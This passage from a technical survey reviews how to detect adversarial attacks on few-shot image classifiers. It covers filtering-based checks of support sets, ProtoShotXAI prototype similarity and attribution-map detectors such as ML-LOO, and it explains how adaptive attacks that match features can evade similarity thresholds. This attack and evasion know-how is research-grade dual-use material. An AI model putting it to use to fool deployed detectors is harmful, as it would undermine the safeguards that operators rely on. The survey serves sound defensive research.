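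The score is based on feature squeezing, a method for detecting adversarial query images. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run the classifier on an image and on a filtered copy, then add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. Their score lies between 0 and 2. Tan and colleagues filter the images the classifier learns from instead of the query image, and they compare logits, whose range differs between classifiers. A relation network's scores run from 0 to 1, while squared distances have no upper limit, so each classifier needs its own threshold.

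### Altered images agree with each other

A simpler test would be to hold out each image in turn and check whether the classifier recognises it from the others. Tan and colleagues call this agreement among the images self-similarity, and they measured it for clean sets and for sets in which they had altered all five images. The table gives the share of held-out images that the classifier labelled correctly when no filter was applied.

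| Classifier and dataset | Clean sets | PGD | Carlini-Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network, miniImageNet | 69.7% | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| Relation network, CUB | 83.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Cross-attention network, miniImageNet | 78.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-attention network, CUB | 87.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Prototypical network, miniImageNet | 67.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Prototypical network, CUB | 84.3% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

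The altered sets did better than the clean ones in every row. The attack optimises the five images together so that clean lynx queries no longer match them, and the easiest way to do that is probably to push all five in roughly the same direction. They therefore end up far from other lynxes but close to one another.

A detector that flagged sets for agreeing too well would raise too many false alarms. The cross-attention network recognised 78.3% of clean held-out images on miniImageNet. If the five tests on a set were independent, all five would succeed for about 29% of clean sets on miniImageNet and about 52% on CUB. A rule that treated perfect agreement as suspicious would wrongly flag all of these sets.

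Looking for the odd one out has a similar weakness. A recent method for CLIP, *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning* (2026), finds noisy support images by computing the few directions $U_k$ that account for most of the variation in a class's embeddings, and then measuring how much of each embedding $f_i$ lies outside them:

$$e_i = \| f_i - U_k U_k^{\top} f_i \|_2^2$$

A large residual $e_i$ suggests a noisy image. But if an attacker has moved all five embeddings the same way, that shift becomes part of the main directions and the residuals can stay small. The residual alone would therefore probably miss a set in which every image has been altered. The method was built for noise, and it combines the residual with a check of semantic similarity.

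Filtering avoids this problem because the held-out photograph is left unfiltered. If the filter removes the perturbation from the other four altered photographs, their embeddings move back towards those of unaltered lynx photographs, while the held-out photograph's embedding stays where the attacker moved it. In a clean set, filtering should barely move the four embeddings.

### The filters

Detection therefore depends on a filter that removes enough of the perturbation to shift the embeddings of altered images but leaves the embeddings of clean images nearly unchanged.

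The filter that worked best was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues first trained one to reproduce the pixels of clean images. It detected altered sets poorly, which they put down to its failure to preserve the classifier's features. A reconstruction can look right and still have a different embedding, and in that case clean sets get high scores too. They therefore trained the autoencoder further, on a loss with a second term:

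$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \left( 0.01\,\frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(x_i)}} + \frac{\|f_i - \hat{f}_i\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(f_i)}} \right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N'$ training images, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, $f_i$ and $\hat{f}_i$ are the features that the few-shot classifier's network computes from them, and $\dim$ is the number of values in each. The first term still penalises differences between pixels, but with a small weight. The second penalises differences between features, which gives the feature-preserving autoencoder its name.

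The idea came from *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018), which trains an autoencoder on a large photo collection and then adapts it to keep the parts of the image that a given classifier uses. The adaptation uses the classifier's loss on labelled images, and a few-shot class has too few of those. Tan and colleagues compared features instead, which requires no labels, so they could train the autoencoder on the usual training classes and apply it to new ones. However, each autoencoder is fitted to one feature extractor. They also tried adding a third term that keeps the logits similar. With the relation network, this made no difference against PGD and slightly lowered the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner variant, from 0.979 to 0.950 on miniImageNet and from 0.974 to 0.971 on CUB.

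The other four filters need no training. Two come from feature squeezing. The median filter slides a window of two by two pixels over the image and replaces one pixel in it with the median of the four. This removes isolated extreme values and keeps most edges. Xu, Evans and Qi replaced the lower right pixel and used the larger of the two middle values as the median. The bit-depth filter rounds colour values to fewer levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, it multiplies the value by $2^i-1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i-1$.

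Total-variation minimisation is more elaborate. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, keep a random selection of pixels and reconstruct the smoothest image that fits them. With a mask $M$ that is 1 for the kept pixels and 0 for the rest, the reconstruction $z$ of an image $x$ minimises

$$\| M \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

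where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns, separately for each colour. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image. Guo and colleagues dropped half of the pixels and set $\lambda$ to 0.03. Their aim was to recover the right label for an attacked query, and on ImageNet this filter managed it for roughly 30 to 40% of images, when the network got 76% right without any attack. Evidently it removes some perturbations and not others.

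The last filter adds normally distributed noise, scaled to the variance of each colour channel. Tan and colleagues included it as a simple comparison because no earlier detector for support sets existed.

### What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues tested the detector on the altered sets described earlier, which were made for 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet and CUB. The relation network took images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the cross-attention and prototypical networks took images of 96 by 96. Each combination of classifier and attack (PGD or a variant of Carlini-Wagner that uses plain gradient descent) had 50 altered sets per class, for a total of 500 across ten miniImageNet classes and 1,250 across 25 CUB classes. Tan and colleagues computed the score from one random split of each set.

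The table gives AUROCs for the stronger attack settings, with PGD first and the Carlini-Wagner variant second.

| Classifier and dataset | Autoencoder | Median | Total variation | Bit depth (rule reversed) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.415 / 0.297 | 0.765 / 0.455 |
| Relation network, CUB | 0.997 / 0.974 | 0.983 / 0.899 | 0.756 / 0.559 | 0.518 / 0.444 | 0.779 / 0.605 |
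| Cross-attention network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.995 / 0.963 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.938 / 0.999 | 0.657 / 0.007 |
| Cross-attention network, CUB | 0.999 / 0.988 | 0.985 / 0.986 | 0.968 / 0.948 | 0.939 / 0.972 | 0.868 / 0.024 |
| Prototypical network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.973 | 0.998 / 0.945 | 0.999 / 0.960 | 0.357 / 0.422 | 0.998 / 0.902 |
| Prototypical network, CUB | 0.999 / 0.942 | 0.997 / 0.929 | 0.999 / 0.928 | 0.057 / 0.261 | 0.997 / 0.885 |

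With the autoencoder, the AUROC was between 0.997 and 0.999 on PGD and between 0.942 and 0.999 on the Carlini-Wagner variant. The median filter did almost as well, and it is practical because it needs no training and works with any classifier. Tan and colleagues also tested weaker attacks, down to 3/255 for PGD, and the autoencoder outperformed the median filter at every strength on the relation and cross-attention networks.

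They give no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, but an AUROC limits how low these can be. At a false positive rate of $\alpha$, a detector with AUROC $A$ misses at most a share $(1-A)/\alpha$ of attacks. (The area above the ROC curve is $1-A$, and it contains a rectangle whose width is $\alpha$ and whose height is the share missed.) Allowing for rounding, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 97% of altered sets at a false positive rate of 5%. An AUROC of 0.979 guarantees only about 58%, and 0.942 guarantees nothing. The real rates are probably much better than these minimums. The AUROCs on PGD are high enough to establish that the detector works well against those attacks at this false positive rate, but the lowest ones on Carlini-Wagner leave this uncertain.

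Feature squeezing had the opposite pattern. At a false positive rate of about 5% on ImageNet, the median filter caught at least 89% of the $\ell_2$ Carlini-Wagner images but only 42% of those made with the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. Xu, Evans and Qi suspected that their filters can't undo larger perturbations. On a query image, the filter has to undo the attack well enough to change the prediction, but in a support set it may be enough to shift four images noticeably away from the fifth, and a large perturbation gives the filter more to remove. This would explain why the same filter did better on PGD in support sets and worse on query images, although neither team tested it.

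Total-variation minimisation did well on prototypical and cross-attention networks, but was close to chance on the relation network against Carlini-Wagner. Noise was the least predictable filter. With the cross-attention network, its AUROCs against Carlini-Wagner were 0.007 and 0.024, far below the 0.5 of random scoring, because the noise almost always changed the logits of clean sets more than those of altered sets. Filtering therefore destabilises the logits of altered sets only if it removes the perturbation. A filter that merely disturbs the images can leave an altered set looking more stable than a clean one.

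### The reversed bit-depth rule

The bit-depth filter had the same problem, and here Tan and colleagues reversed the rule for all three classifiers, because they noticed that detection improved when low scores counted as suspicious instead of high ones. The figures in the table appear to follow the reversed rule, since they match the description of the filter as working reasonably well on cross-attention networks and poorly on the other two classifiers.

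Reversing a rule turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so under the original rule the cross-attention network would have scored between 0.001 and 0.062, and the prototypical network on CUB would have scored 0.943 against PGD instead of 0.057. Neither direction suits both classifiers. Without altered sets to test this filter on, a user could not know which direction to choose. With this filter, the method therefore loses its main advantage, that it needs no examples of attacks.

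The filter's bit depth may partly explain the poor result. The filter reduced each colour to six bits, or 64 levels about four brightness steps apart, so rounding moves a value by at most about two steps. This leaves most of a PGD perturbation of 12 brightness steps in place. Results from feature squeezing also suggest that rounding to more bits removes less of the attack. On attacked ImageNet images, rounding to four bits restored the right label for 52% and rounding to five bits for only 31%, compared with 68% for the median filter.

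### Other scores and baselines

Tan and colleagues also tried a score based on labels alone. It holds out each of the $n$ support images in turn, filters the others, and counts how often the classifier fails to assign the held-out image to its class $c$:

$$U'_{adv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j h\big(r(S_{i,aux}), Q_{i,aux}\big)_j \neq c\Big]$$

This score did much worse. With the autoencoder, it was still good on the cross-attention network (0.821 to 0.998), but on the relation network it ranged from 0.326 to 0.723. With the median filter on prototypical networks, it was between 0.000 and 0.004, meaning altered sets nearly always produced fewer errors than clean ones.

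In the invented example, filtering lowers the altered photograph's lynx logit from −12 to −27, but the next best class is at −30, so the label is still "lynx" and the label-based score, $U'_{adv}$, does not reflect the drop. A clean photograph of an unusual lynx may get the wrong label both before and after filtering, and $U'_{adv}$ counts that as a sign of an attack because it does not compare the two labels. Tan and colleagues conclude that logits are more informative, which holds in every setting with the autoencoder and the median filter. With total-variation minimisation, however, the label-based score beat $U_{adv}$ on the relation network for both datasets and both attacks, for example by 0.764 to 0.520.

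The two baselines were general methods for spotting unusual inputs. ODIN, designed for images from outside a classifier's training classes, first changes the image slightly to make the classifier more confident, then divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x, T) = \frac{\exp(h_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j(x)/T)}$$

It flags the input if the highest probability is below a threshold. Tan and colleagues used the recommended temperature of 100 and changed each colour value by 0.002. The isolation forest splits the data again and again at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual point is soon alone in its branch, so a short average path from the root of the tree means a suspicious input. With $\mathbb{E}(\text{height})$ for the average path length and $c(M)$ for the length expected in a tree of $M$ nodes, the score is

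$$s = 2^{-\mathbb{E}(\text{height})/c(M)}$$

and values near 1 are suspicious. Both baselines performed well in some settings and failed in others. ODIN looks for low confidence, which is a doubtful sign here, given how reliably altered images match one another. The isolation forest even had some help, because Tan and colleagues chose its number of trees (four for the cross-attention network and 1,000 for the relation network) on a validation set that included altered images. The autoencoder's training used none.

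### One altered image, or one labelled image

An attacker can also alter just one of the five images. When Tan and colleagues tested this on the cross-attention network with the autoencoder, the AUROC dropped, but they judged detection still reasonable.

The random split itself lowers the AUROC, because it holds out the altered image in one case out of five. The filter then processes four clean photographs, and the score should look much like that of a clean set. If the detector does no better than chance on those cases and gets all the others right, the AUROC is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several splits. Using all five puts the altered image among the filtered ones four times, but requires computing ten sets of logits instead of two. Even then, it is only one of four filtered images, so removing its perturbation shifts the class average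 less than if all four were altered. Tan and colleagues expect results for two, three or four altered images to fall between the two cases they tested, which is plausible but unproven.

This weakness is easier to accept because trimming rules such as those in FCert and LeFCert work well in this case. The filtering detector works best when all five images are altered, so a user could run it on a new support set and then classify with trimmed distances. The combination would need its own tests, especially with three or four altered images.

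The method needs at least two labelled images per class, because holding out the only image would leave nothing to learn the class from. Tan and colleagues tested only five images per class, so how the score behaves with two or three is an open question. Clean scores may well vary more, because an average over one or two filtered images is less stable than an average over four.

### How demanding the attacks were

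Tan and colleagues gave their main PGD attack a budget of 12/255, or about 0.047, and a step size of 0.05, so a single step is larger than the budget. The projection therefore shortens most steps, and the attack comes closer to repeating FGSM at full strength. They list no smaller step for the budgets of 6/255 and 3/255. If they used the same step, every step moved each colour value to one end of its permitted range or the other.

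The attacks still succeeded almost every time on the altered sets. But a perturbation that uses the full budget nearly everywhere may be easier to filter out than one found by a more careful search, and median filters are particularly good at removing scattered extremes. The AUROCs of 0.999 are therefore less impressive than they look. Tan and colleagues say that finding the best attack settings was not their main aim. Their Carlini-Wagner variant doesn't cap the size of the perturbation, and they report no typical size, so it is hard to judge how visible the changes were.

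The tests also left out the ASP and swap attacks of Oldewage and colleagues, both of which would be informative. The version of ASP described earlier alters 20% of each class's images, or one image per class in a 5-shot task, which is the harder case for this detector. The swap attack perturbs each image as if it were a query, so the altered images need not end up close together and may lack the self-similarity that motivated the method. Liu and colleagues' backdoor alters the whole support set, which should make it easier to detect, but it is designed to leave clean queries correctly classified, so it may not push the images as far from their class.

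More important, none of the attacks targeted the filter. The attacker in these tests knows the classifier's weights, its architecture and the support set, but optimises only for classifier errors. The autoencoder is a differentiable neural network, so an attacker with a copy could add $U_{adv}$ to the loss and look for images that survive filtering. Lai and colleagues point out that defences without a proof remain open to attacks designed around them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports effective attacks of this kind on feature squeezing, against both its separate filters and the combined detector.

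### Setting a threshold and moving to CLIP

As with other few-shot detectors, the threshold has to be set using classes with plenty of clean images, which here are the training classes. The autoencoder is the weakest part of the method because it learned to preserve features on training images from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues found that clean sets from new classes kept consistent logits, but their new classes were other birds after training on birds, or other everyday objects and animals after training on miniImageNet. On X-rays or satellite photographs, the autoencoder might reconstruct clean images badly and cause false alarms. The median filter needs no training, but it could blur details that matter in such images.

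The tests did not include CLIP, but the score carries over to Tip-Adapter without much change. Let $f$ be the embedding of the held-out image, $F_j$ the stored embeddings of the other images in its class, and $F'_j$ their embeddings after filtering. The zero-shot term of the logits is the same before and after, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$U_{adv} = \alpha \left| \sum_j \Big( e^{-\beta(1 - f \cdot F'_j)} - e^{-\beta(1 - f \cdot F_j)} \Big) \right|$$

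What CLIP learned from text therefore does not affect how well altered images are detected. The median filter could be used unchanged, but the autoencoder would have to be retrained using CLIP's image encoder. The retrained autoencoder would then work for anyone using the same encoder, as long as they did not change the encoder's weights.

Methods that train on the support images, such as CoOp and LoRA, are a worse fit for this detector. It would have to train the classifier twice for each split, once on the original images and once on the filtered ones, and any random difference between the two runs would add to the score. It would be simpler to compute the score with Tip-Adapter or plain prototypes on CLIP's original embeddings, and train only on sets that pass. But the detector would then examine a different classifier from the one the attacker may have targeted, and an altered set that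 disrupts CoOp's training might not stand out in the original embeddings.

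## Comparing an image with class prototypes: ProtoShotXAI

If the support set is clean and the attacker alters the query, the labelled images can serve as a reference. A photograph that the classifier labels "lynx" should have an embedding close to those of the labelled lynxes, so a large gap is suspicious. *ProtoShotXAI* (Hess and Ditzler, 2023) gives a way to measure that gap. Hess and Ditzler designed it to explain neural networks' decisions (XAI stands for explainable AI), and detecting attacks was one of several uses they tried.

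### The score

An ordinary classifier ends with a layer that holds a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. To compute the logit of a class, it multiplies each value in the embedding $f(x)$ by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. ProtoShotXAI stops before the addition and keeps the list of products, $f(x) \odot w_c$, which records how much each feature contributed to the logit. It computes the same list for $N$ labelled images $x_i$ of the class and averages the lists into a weighted prototype:

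$$p_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \odot w_c$$

The score is the cosine similarity between this prototype and the query's own list:

$$z_c(x) = \frac{p_c \cdot \big(f(x) \odot w_c\big)}{\|p_c\|_2 \, \|f(x) \odot w_c\|_2}$$

The paper's formula squares both vector lengths in the denominator. This is probably a misprint, because the measure is called cosine similarity in the text, and squaring the lengths would make the score also depend on the embedding's length.

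An invented example with three features, whose weights for the digit "four" are 2, 1 and −1, shows what the score adds to the logit:

| | Features | Weighted values | Their sum | Score for "four" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of labelled fours | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 2, −1 | 7 | |
| Clean four | 3, 3, 1 | 6, 3, −1 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Altered image | 0, 13, 5 | 0, 13, −5 | 8 | 0.35 |

The clean four and the altered image have the same logit for "four", but their scores differ. This is because labelled fours get most of their logit from the first feature, while the altered image gets all of its logit from the second.

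The query and the prototype are multiplied by the same weights, so the formula squares each weight and its sign has no effect. The score therefore depends mostly on features that count strongly for or against the class. In Hess and Ditzler's digit classifier, the features are never negative, so the formula gives scores between 0 and 1.

Many few-shot classifiers have no final layer of class weights. For these, Hess and Ditzler set all the weights to one, which reduces $z_c$ to the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and the ordinary prototype. Some few-shot classifiers already choose the class by this similarity, so the score adds no new information for them. A prototypical network with Euclidean distance also uses the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores.

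### From scores to attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an image a score for its contribution to the model's output. ProtoShotXAI builds one by covering the query image bit by bit. For each pixel, it replaces the pixel with a neutral value, recomputes the similarity and subtracts the result from the original:

$$a_{ij} = z_c(x) - z_c\big(x \text{ with pixel } (i,j) \text{ covered}\big)$$

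A positive value means that covering the pixel made the image less similar to the class, so the pixel was evidence for the class, and a negative value means that covering it made the image more similar. The neutral value is black for digits. For photographs, Hess and Ditzler used an average colour and covered a square extending 15 pixels in each direction, because covering a single pixel out of 50,000 changes little.

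ProtoShotXAI tests its method on a few-shot network, using an Omniglot character with three separate parts. The map gave the most weight to the top left part and the least to the top right. To check this, the paper erases each part completely in turn. The similarity fell most without the top left part and hardly at all without the top right one.

The maps take a lot of computation. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph needs 50,176 covered copies. Making 250 maps for ResNet50, a common image classifier, took about 12 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, or nearly three minutes per map. The score alone needs only the embedding the classifier has already computed.

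These maps describe the query, but the labelled support images also contribute to a few-shot decision. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) maps which regions of the support images led to the result, for models that label every pixel of an image. The paper's purpose is explanation, but such a map might also help a user trace a wrong label back to a tampered example.

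### The experiment with altered digits

For the detection experiment, Hess and Ditzler trained a small convolutional network on MNIST conventionally, with thousands of images per digit. The network had 128 features and reached 99.2% accuracy. They altered test images with FGSM, the single-step attack, and built each prototype from 100 images.

On altered digits, the attribution maps from every method tested were noisy and gave "little-to-no insight". Plotting the weighted values behind the score did reveal a difference between clean and altered digits. For a clean four, these values had prominent peaks in the same places as the prototype for "four". The same image matched the prototype for "five" poorly, and many of the values in that comparison were negative. An altered four matched neither prototype well, but it fitted "five" slightly better than "four", and the network labelled it a five.

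Hess and Ditzler then computed scores for 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images. (They describe all the images as fours in a caption, but the MNIST test set has only 982 fours, so the images probably included other digits.) The altered images scored much lower on average and their scores varied more, though the two groups overlapped somewhat. A detector can therefore flag any image that scores below a threshold.

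The paper shows this detector's performance as an ROC curve, but the text gives no AUROC or detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so the result is hard to compare with those of other detectors. The paper also omits the attack's budget $\varepsilon$. The budget matters because researchers often allow much larger changes on MNIST than on photographs, and a large FGSM step may disturb the features more than an attacker needs to.

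Their explanation is that the attack breaks the link between an image's features and the class weights. A clean image's features align strongly with its own class, but an altered image's features don't align strongly with any class, so small chance correlations determine the label. This is plausible for FGSM, which in its basic form pushes the image away from "four" without steering it towards any other digit.

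### The detector needs a class

The score compares an image with a single class, which someone has to choose. Hess and Ditzler used what they call in-class scores. In their example, the network labelled an altered image of a four as a five, but the in-class prototype was "four", the true class. The detector therefore appears to have relied on the true class, which is unknown when a query arrives.

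If the true class were known, a detector wouldn't need a similarity score. It could flag every image whose true label differs from the network's label. This would catch every attack that changed the label, and the only false alarms would be the 0.8% of clean digits that the network gets wrong. The ROC curve is therefore evidence that FGSM moves images away from their true class, but not that an operator could detect the attacked images.

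An operator would have to use the predicted class instead. Clean images would score almost the same, because the network labels nearly all of them correctly. But ProtoShotXAI would compare successful attacks with the class the network mistook them for, which they usually resemble more than their true class. The altered four in the example would probably still stand out, since it also matched "five" poorly, but that is only one image. Hess and Ditzler report no detection results for predicted classes.

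If a few-shot classifier picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, the predicted class always has the highest score, so after this switch an image cannot score lower than it did with its true class. At the same threshold, the detector therefore catches no more attacks than before, and possibly far fewer.

The predicted-class detector flags images that resemble none of the known classes. In the five-animal survey, it would flag a photograph of a wolf, and perhaps a lynx seen from an odd angle. In another experiment, Hess and Ditzler slowly rotated an image of a six, and the scores shifted from one class to the next over 20 to 30 degrees before the network settled on its new label. So an unusual but harmless image can become less similar to its class while still being labeled correctly.

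### Prototypes from five images instead of 100

Hess and Ditzler used Omniglot only for explanations, although they could also have tested detection on it. Their few-shot network reached 98.1% accuracy on Omniglot's 20-way 1-shot tasks. Unlike the MNIST detector, a few-shot detector would usually lack class weights and would compute its prototypes from far fewer images.

A rough calculation shows why the number of images matters. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a class mean and a deviation specific to the image, and the deviations of different images are unrelated. With hundreds of dimensions, they are then nearly at right angles to each other and to the mean. If the squared length of a typical deviation is $r$ times that of the mean, a clean query's similarity to a prototype built from $N$ images is about

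$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r)(1+r/N)}}$$

With $r=1$, this gives 0.70 for 100 images, 0.65 for five and 0.50 for one. If an operator set the threshold at 0.6 using prototypes from 100 images, the detector would pass a typical clean query in a 5-shot task but flag one in a 1-shot task. An operator who sets the threshold on other classes should therefore build each prototype from only as many images as the real task provides. Scores will also vary more from task to task when prototypes are built from few images. Hess and Ditzler saw a similar effect in their attribution maps, which changed with the choice of labelled images. The maps quickly became more stable between one and 20 images and hardly varied beyond 100.

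With CLIP, an operator could compute the similarity from the image embeddings alone or use a class's text embedding as $w_c$. The second option is possible because zero-shot CLIP takes the dot product of the image and text embeddings, just as an ordinary final layer does with its input and weights. Hess and Ditzler published no tests of either version.

### Attacks that aim at the wrong prototype

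The experiment used only FGSM, which Hess and Ditzler describe as one of the simplest attacks, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. Older research on other networks gives good reason to doubt that adversarial features generally fail to align with any class.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a source image so that its features copied those of a guide image from another class. With $\phi$ for the features at a chosen layer, they looked for the image $x'$ that minimises

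$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty < \delta$$

They ran this on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, with $\delta$ set to 10 of 255 brightness steps, using the layer just before classification in an early ImageNet network. The network assigned the guide's label to 95% of the altered images and the source's label to none. In a larger set of over 20,000 pairs, the altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than images of the same class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. In two further tests, its position among the features of natural images was not unusual. If the guide is a typical member of its class, the altered image should be about as similar to the prototype as the guide is, and a threshold on similarity would not detect it.

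Attacks that target a specific label can have a similar effect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared average distances in the last convolutional layer and found many adversarial images far from real images of their original class. The great majority were closer to the class the attacker had chosen.

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from face recognition. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked systems that average the features of up to 50 photographs of a person into a template, which is a prototype under another name. A system accepts a new photograph as that person if it is close enough to the template. The attack repeatedly moves the photograph's features towards the template $t$ of someone else:

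$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{g}{\max |g|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|t - f(x)\|_2^2$$

Each step changes any colour value by at most one brightness level, and the attack stops once the system accepts the photograph or after 500 steps.

The system based on cosine distance accepted photographs with a similarity above about 0.85. Only one in 1,000 comparisons between different people exceeded that threshold, but the attack matched every template it targeted. For example, single photographs of six people from outside the dataset each passed for all 2,622 people in it. The altered photographs averaged between 0.989 and 0.996 in visual similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The attack fooled the network's own classifier for about 98% of targets, and it needed the least visible changes to fool the cosine system.

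This acceptance rule is essentially the predicted-class detector with all weights set to one. An adaptive attack often has to balance two aims, but here it needs only one, because moving a lynx photograph towards the wildcat prototype changes its label and makes it look like a more typical wildcat. Class weights would not prevent this, since the attacker could aim at the weighted prototype instead.

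The detector could still catch attacks that stop early. Suppose clean images lie about 25 degrees from their own prototype, a similarity of 0.91, and two prototypes are 80 degrees apart. An image on the border between them is at least 40 degrees from both, so its similarity to either is at most 0.77. Carlini-Wagner attacks with no margin tend to end near such a border, so flagging images with a similarity below 0.8 would catch them. It would miss an attacker who continues towards the wrong prototype until the similarity reaches 0.91. Also flagging images that are unusually close to a prototype would not help, because the attacker can stop at a distance typical of clean images.

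It is unclear how often this would work against few-shot classifiers. Rozsa and colleagues set no limit on the total change to a photograph, and both attacks targeted networks from before 2016. A tight budget such as 8/255 might keep some images from getting close enough to the wrong prototype, especially if the classifier was adversarially trained.

One possible improvement is to compare the query with prototypes at several layers. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the features of their altered images, those from early layers were closer to the source and those from later layers were closer to the guide. A lynx altered to match the wildcat prototype in the last layer might therefore still resemble the labelled lynxes in an earlier one. But early features separate classes less well, so the closest prototype would also differ between layers more often for clean images.

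## Detecting attacks from attribution maps

If an attacker alters a lynx photograph so that its embedding lands on the wildcat prototype, a detector that checks only the embedding's position will miss the attack. The attribution map might still differ from that of a real wildcat. A real wildcat's label should come from its head, coat and tail, whereas the altered photograph, which still shows a lynx, gets its label from thousands of tiny changes scattered across the image.

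Hess and Ditzler saw little but noise in the attribution maps of altered digits. Other researchers reduce each map to a single number or train a second classifier on the maps.

### Leave-one-out, SHAP and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out. Like ProtoShotXAI, it covers one feature of the image at a time, such as a pixel, but it records the fall in the probability of the predicted class $c$ instead of in a similarity:

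$$\phi_i(x) = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here $f(x)_c$ is that probability and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with feature $i$ set to zero.

Leave-one-out can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a model gives "lynx" a probability of 0.9 if it sees the ear tufts, the spotted coat or both, and 0.1 if it sees neither. Covering either one changes nothing, so both score zero. SHAP solves this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added to a blank image:

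$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when given only the features in $S$. In the example, the tufts add 0.8 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their score is the average, 0.4. The coat also scores 0.4. An image has too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so in practice SHAP values are approximations.

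Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image the layer found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ and adds the grids up:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

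$Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while leave-one-out takes an extra pass for every feature. However, the Grad-CAM map is only as fine as the layer's grid.

### ML-LOO: measuring the spread of a map

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, compared leave-one-out maps of small photographs before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack. The scores in the attacked images' maps were more spread out. To measure the spread, they took the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores:

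$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75}(\phi(x)) - Q_{0.25}(\phi(x))$$

In its basic form, the detector flags an image if this number exceeds a threshold. The example below uses invented scores for a photograph divided into eight patches, with the second and sixth values as the quartiles.

| Photograph | Fall in probability when each patch is covered, sorted | IQR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled "lynx" | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.30 | 0.02 |
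| Altered, labelled "wildcat" | −0.20, −0.12, −0.05, 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25 | 0.22 |

Negative values mean that covering the patch made the label more probable. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, and found the interquartile range slightly better. The example suggests that this is because a single very important patch doesn't affect the interquartile range. The clean lynx has one such patch, which raises its standard deviation to 0.09, not far below the altered image's 0.14.

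Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into unstable regions, where small changes to the input have large effects. Low confidence may also explain part of the spread in the attribution maps, which the interquartile range measures. With two classes, a small change $\Delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. At $p = 0.99$ that is $0.01\Delta$, and at $p = 0.55$ it is $0.25\Delta$. An image just over the decision boundary therefore has a map about 25 times as spread out as a confidently labelled one, even if its logits are no more sensitive to the input. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the interquartile range did poorly once the attacks varied in confidence.

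Their solution was to look at inner layers too. If an attacked image ends up confidently in the wrong class, its features drift away from those of the original gradually, layer by layer, so the middle layers may still show signs of uncertainty. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, the scores are

$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

The same covered copies work for all neurons, so this requires no further runs of the model. Because neurons differ in scale, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) combines their spreads by logistic regression, which must be trained on both clean and attacked images. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 pairs for each attack and tested it on another 1,000. The table shows the share of attacks caught at false positive rates of 1% and 5% for two types of convolutional network, ResNet and DenseNet.

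| Network and dataset | Carlini-Wagner: AUROC | Caught at 1% / 5% | PGD: AUROC | Caught at 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 86% / 98% | 0.999 | 96% / 98% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 33% / 84% | 0.997 | 99% / 99% |
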